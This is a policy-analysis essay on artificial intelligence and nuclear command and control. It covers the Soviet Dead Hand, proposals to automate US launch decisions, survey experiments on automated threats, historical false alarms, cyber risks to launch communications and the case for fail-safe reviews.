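The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could launch nuclear weapons even if its leaders were dead. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

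Leaders who trust such a system have less need to launch on warning, because they can wait to see whether the missiles are real. False radar data would not trigger the system either, since its sensors respond to explosions. But its second condition is loss of contact with the leadership, which a cyberattack might cause. If a single nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil while hackers had cut off that contact, the official in the bunker could have received launch authority while the leaders were still alive.

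Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider a system that would act much earlier. The president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and give the order. They argued that there might otherwise be too little time to respond, because a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and stealthy, low-flying cruise missiles might hit the command system before anyone noticed them.

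Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles by road and rail. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they would face the same shortage of time and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin found serious drawbacks in all three, but they also conceded that AI is "no panacea" and that a nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decision, not the particular remedy they proposed.

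Automation solves less of the problem than the War on the Rocks article proposing it suggests. A faster computer does not help against a missile that the sensors miss. If the sensors do report a missile, the proposed system would act on data that an intruder could have forged, with no person to question it. A reply in the same publication called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster" and said that the proposal overestimated both the threat and what automation could do.

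Schwartz and Horowitz list further objections. In 1983 a Soviet officer decided that a computer's missile warning was false and did not pass it on. An officer who trusted the machine more might have done so. Researchers call such excessive trust automation bias. Machines can also act too fast for people to correct them, and the destruction of a city by a nuclear weapon could not be reversed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, before the market recovered.

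### Could AI buy time instead?

Few specialists want AI to make the launch decision, but some think it could help the people who do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the optimists' case in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. AI can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than human analysts can. It might catch real attacks sooner and dismiss false alarms more reliably, leaving the president more time to decide. It might also find weaknesses in a country's own NC3 before an enemy does. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two of the optimists Schwartz and Horowitz quote, still insist that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

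Schwartz and Horowitz point out that AI would add less when watching North Korea than when watching Russia, because a smaller arsenal produces less data to sort through. Such a system would also have very little training data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there are no data from nuclear wars, and that engineers have long struggled to build AI that an opponent cannot mislead by manipulating its inputs.

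Long before modern AI, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly information that fitted their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to the nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. An AI system that combined more sources might avoid that mistake, but leaders would gain time only if they trusted its output.

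### Do automated threats work?

A state might also automate its weapons to get its way in a crisis. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would bring retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In theory, handing the launch decision to a computer would have the same effect.

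They tested this idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version he keeps the decision for himself, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

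In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
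| Support for defying it | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of participants supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version they read.

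These results do not fit the theory well, which holds that people back down from an automated threat because they find it more believable. The public in the second study believed the automated threat more but did not clearly back down. The MPs were less willing to defy the computer than Putin, although they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at almost the same level, 39.1 per cent when the computer would decide and 38.5 per cent when Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine and chosen to avoid the worst outcome, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation.

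*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first public study found both. For the MPs, who are closest to the people who would have to decide, stating the threat openly, rather than automating it, made it more believable. *Out of the Loop*, also by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports that the MPs' estimate was 34.3 per cent after a vague warning from Putin, about four points lower than after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

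The surveys did not mention hacking and stated as fact that the automated system was on. A real government would have to wonder whether such a claim was a bluff, and whether someone might disable the system or trick it into firing. The wargame players who planned to announce a dead hand hoped that Other State would give up on its exploit, but neither study can show whether it would. No experiment seems to have tested whether leaders who suspect hacking would launch on warning, whether AI analysis of sensor data would make them wait longer, or whether they would trust an exploit more if AI had found it.

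### Laws and pledges on human control

The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence policy act, states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", but it contains no ban and sets no penalty. These safeguards include the checking of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section also supports using AI to make strategic communications and warning networks more secure.

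A stricter rule in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had not moved past committee.

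International commitments to human control of nuclear weapons are only pledges. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of these weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this agreement a valuable first step. Speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from it. Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control, but Russia has not. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

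Governments have yet to agree on what human control means, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). The definition matters because Moscow could argue that Perimeter, which left the last decision to an official in a bunker, keeps a human in control. A ban on AI launch decisions would not cover predelegation, which hands authority from one person to another. A president who ordered a launch because of a forged warning would have complied with rules that require human control or ban AI launch decisions.

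## Evidence from real systems: past failures and what AI adds

There is no public record of hackers feeding a president a forged missile warning. But ordinary faults have caused several false warnings, which show how officers responded when the data were wrong.

### False alarms and a lost squadron

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely indicated a Soviet missile attack. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to ring the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The alarm lasted only minutes because officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Two months earlier, the Air Force had accepted the computers even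 though GAO had told it they were inadequate.

On 3 June 1980, command posts again received warning of a Soviet attack, and bomber crews started their engines. This alarm also lasted minutes. The number of missiles on the screens jumped from 2 to 0 to 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, and operators realised something was wrong. A second false alert followed on 6 June. The cause was a 46-cent computer chip that "simply wore out", according to a Pentagon document quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* In 1985 GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities had cost over $16 million.

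In a 1980 memo to President Carter, which Time summarised, Defence Secretary Harold Brown accepted that the automated parts of the system would sometimes produce misleading information, but said there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The missiles did not appear on Soviet radar some minutes later, when they should have.

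These cases are reassuring about accidents, but less so about spoofing. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose in computers between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check the screens against the sensors. The 1980 figures were also absurd, whereas an intruder would presumably choose believable numbers and might try to corrupt more than one source.

The failure of 23 October 2010 affected control of the missiles, not warning. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, five underground launch centres take turns querying a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. One centre began transmitting out of turn and the signals jammed, which Air & Space Forces Magazine compared to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. The disruption lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Crews ended it by moving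 control of all 50 missiles to one centre.

The Air Force said it could have launched the missiles throughout, from an aircraft if necessary. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, disagreed. In NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications*, he said the missiles were "not launchable" and that the backup could not have launched them either. If he was right, one faulty part briefly disabled a ninth of the country's land-based missiles, though not its submarines or bombers.

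The Air Force traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card, Blair wrote in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). Until then, officials had thought hackers might have got in. Security teams took several hours to inspect all 50 launch sites, and four days later the Air Force was still analysing the cause. In a crisis, a government might not have hours, let alone days, to find the cause, which supports Acton's worry that it might mistake a breakdown for sabotage.

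### What official reviews have found

All four incidents were faults, not attacks. No government has publicly confirmed a cyberattack that disrupted a nuclear-armed state's NC3. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an attacker would want to keep its access secret and a victim would have little reason to reveal the weakness.

President Obama responded to the 2010 failure by ordering a search for similar weaknesses. Officials involved told Blair that investigators had found internet connections at the Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. The review's conclusions are still classified, so outsiders cannot check Blair's account or learn whether the Air Force has fixed all the weaknesses.

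The review covered only land-based missiles. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the rest of the nuclear arsenal had not yet had a full cyber inspection. At about the same time, General Kehler said he was confident that the systems had no significant vulnerability, which may have been true but had not been fully checked.

### What AI adds to hacking

Inspectors and intruders can now both use AI, a tool the 2010 investigators lacked. According to Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has shown that AI can discover vulnerabilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) cites Anthropic's evidence from that September that states and others are trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations.

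None of this shows that AI could break into a network like NC3. A model can study publicly available software in full and check whether an attack works, but an attacker targeting an enemy's NC3 has to work from whatever spies have learned and cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, adding that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target. Staying inside the network to learn more gives the defenders more chances to detect the intruder.

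Isolation and old equipment are further obstacles. AI cannot find a software flaw in a device that has no software. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that states could respond to better hacking by isolating their systems more rigorously and combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. He admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who run the system. The protection that old equipment provides is also temporary. As the United States replaces analogue equipment with digital, results from ordinary computer systems will apply more closely to NC3.

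Defenders have a large advantage because they own the system. They can give an AI model the designs and the code, let it search a full copy of the system for flaws, and repair the ones it finds. Scharre and Depp report that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity is continuing even though nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon. But repairs take time because the armed forces have to test every change to a system that must never stop working, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it in the meantime.

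### Five channels

Better hacking need not make an attacker confident of blocking launch orders, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state can send the orders over five channels, and an attacker must cut all of them. If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of cutting each channel, and the channels fail independently, the chance of cutting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Raising the chance for each channel to 90 per cent raises the chance of cutting all five to about 59 per cent.

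The channels may not fail independently, since they may share software, a supplier or a power source. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they have a common flaw that lets the attacker cut all five at once, and that they otherwise fail independently. If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of cutting each channel separately, the overall chance of cutting all five is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.08), or about 26 per cent.

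| Chance of cutting each channel | Chance of cutting all five, no shared flaw | Chance of cutting all five, with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 26% |
| 90% | 59% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 96% |

An attacker who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of blocking an order would need about a 99 per cent chance of success on every channel. The shared flaw matters most for a weaker attacker. If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance on each channel, the flaw more than triples the overall chance of success, and adding more channels with the same flaw could never bring it below 20 per cent. Running different software on each channel would help the defender more than adding channels that run the same software.

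AI could therefore matter most by finding shared flaws, which would help whichever side found them first. The 20 per cent chance would no longer apply to an attacker who knew that such a flaw existed. If a defender removed the flaw, the figures in the middle column would apply again.

The table gives the chance of cutting communications, not of escaping retaliation. Even complete success might only delay it, like Acton's "pause button".

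### Could advanced AI end mutual vulnerability?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and they doubt that it will. On 80,000 Hours, they say a state might escape retaliation in three ways: by destroying all the enemy's weapons, disabling its NC3, or shooting down whatever it launches. They regard hacking as the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3 and the hardest to assess, but think it would mainly buy time for attacks on submarines and mobile missiles.

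Those attacks would have to succeed almost completely, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's estimate. Many defences are also cheap, such as hiding mobile launchers under netting, building decoys or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Some governments have also prepared for losing their communications. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which a cyberattack on London's communications would not cancel. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

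Fearon reaches a similar view, arguing that even a superintelligent machine could not test a disarming strike in advance, so it could not reliably estimate the odds that thousands of uncertain steps would all succeed. He thinks cyberattacks could make all complex military operations less certain, including the attacker's own. If both sides were equally exposed, this might make leaders slightly less willing to start a war.

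The opposing case depends more on cost than on hacking. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable rather than impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country ahead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to catch surviving missiles. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that an AI with Mythos's ability to find flaws could help confuse the system, slow it down or make its operators doubt it.

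Pimpale's tenfold saving is hard to derive from his own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production would also have to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there, since many components are expensive because of testing and design, not materials. But production also involves welding, assembly and raw materials, and he says his forecast does not depend on better robots.

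A smaller saving might still help a country with a long lead. Fearon and Winter-Levy both rely on the defender having time to respond, and Lalwani concedes that very fast AI progress could change the calculation. But satellites and interceptors take years to build and launch, and the countries they threaten can see this happening. A hidden exploit offers a better chance of surprise, though it could not replace the hardware needed to find and destroy submarines.

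Analysts also disagree about whether better sensors would favour the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike, with Edward Geist of RAND. Geist expects AI to improve deception as well, and calls it a "fog of war machine".

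The sceptics have the stronger case about whether a disarming strike would work, but leaders might still act out of fear of one. Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning before anyone finishes building the new weapons. Fearon, who thinks a disarming strike would probably fail, also warns that the measures states take to protect their ability to retaliate could be dangerous. A leader also does not need 95 per cent confidence to take a risk in a crisis. In the wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, an intelligence briefing was enough to embolden some teams.

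### AI inside NC3

AI is also entering the systems that an attacker would target, though much of it is simple. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes programs that each do one job, such as predicting when equipment will fail. Early-warning systems use software with fixed rules to identify a launch, work out the missile's path and pass the result to a person for checking. A newer NORAD program, Pathfinder, combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

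*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

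Estimates of how quickly countries are adding AI to their nuclear systems differ. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, while the Irregular Warfare Center describes three powers adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". The publicly known American projects look more like the first description, but secrecy makes any estimate uncertain, especially for Russia and China.

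Agahi suggests that AI could recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, and a similar check on outgoing messages might have caught the errors caused by the broken chip in 1980. But an intruder could also corrupt each new program. Software that discards false tracks could discard real ones, and software that combines sensor data could turn one piece of false data into a high-confidence report of an attack. If the same AI model guarded several communication channels, a weakness in it could become the shared flaw in the five-channel example.

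AI could also make errors harder to spot. In 1980 the numbers on the screen were plainly wrong, but the Arms Control Association points out that AI systems often sound confident when they are mistaken. In 1979 officers could check the data from the satellites and radars. Officers who see a single picture built from 300 sources will need access to the original data and enough time to check it.

Testing offers only partial reassurance. In *On the Horizon*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025) argue that decision-makers need guarantees about a program's worst-case behaviour, because a program that is right on average may still fail in a critical case. Engineers can now prove such guarantees for some kinds of AI, but a proof about how a program handles its inputs would not show that the inputs were genuine.

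### The case for fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and related systems. The organisation argues that requiring a human decision is not enough if the human depends on assessments produced by AI. It also warns that older reviews assumed systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, and that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

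The American record supports the proposal. The 2010 fault was not malicious, but the search that followed reportedly found a way for hackers to disable missiles. A regular review might have found that weakness before 50 missiles dropped out of contact. The record also shows that a review achieves little if nobody acts on it, since GAO had warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers before the false alarms began.

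AI makes such reviews harder to keep current. An inspection of a circuit card stays valid until someone replaces the card, but an update can change how an AI system behaves throughout the network. Reviewers would need to return after major updates and test the connected systems together, including the commercial software and data they rely on. Their findings would have to stay secret, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. A government could still do a review without a treaty or a rival's cooperation, and would benefit from the repairs even if no other country did the same.
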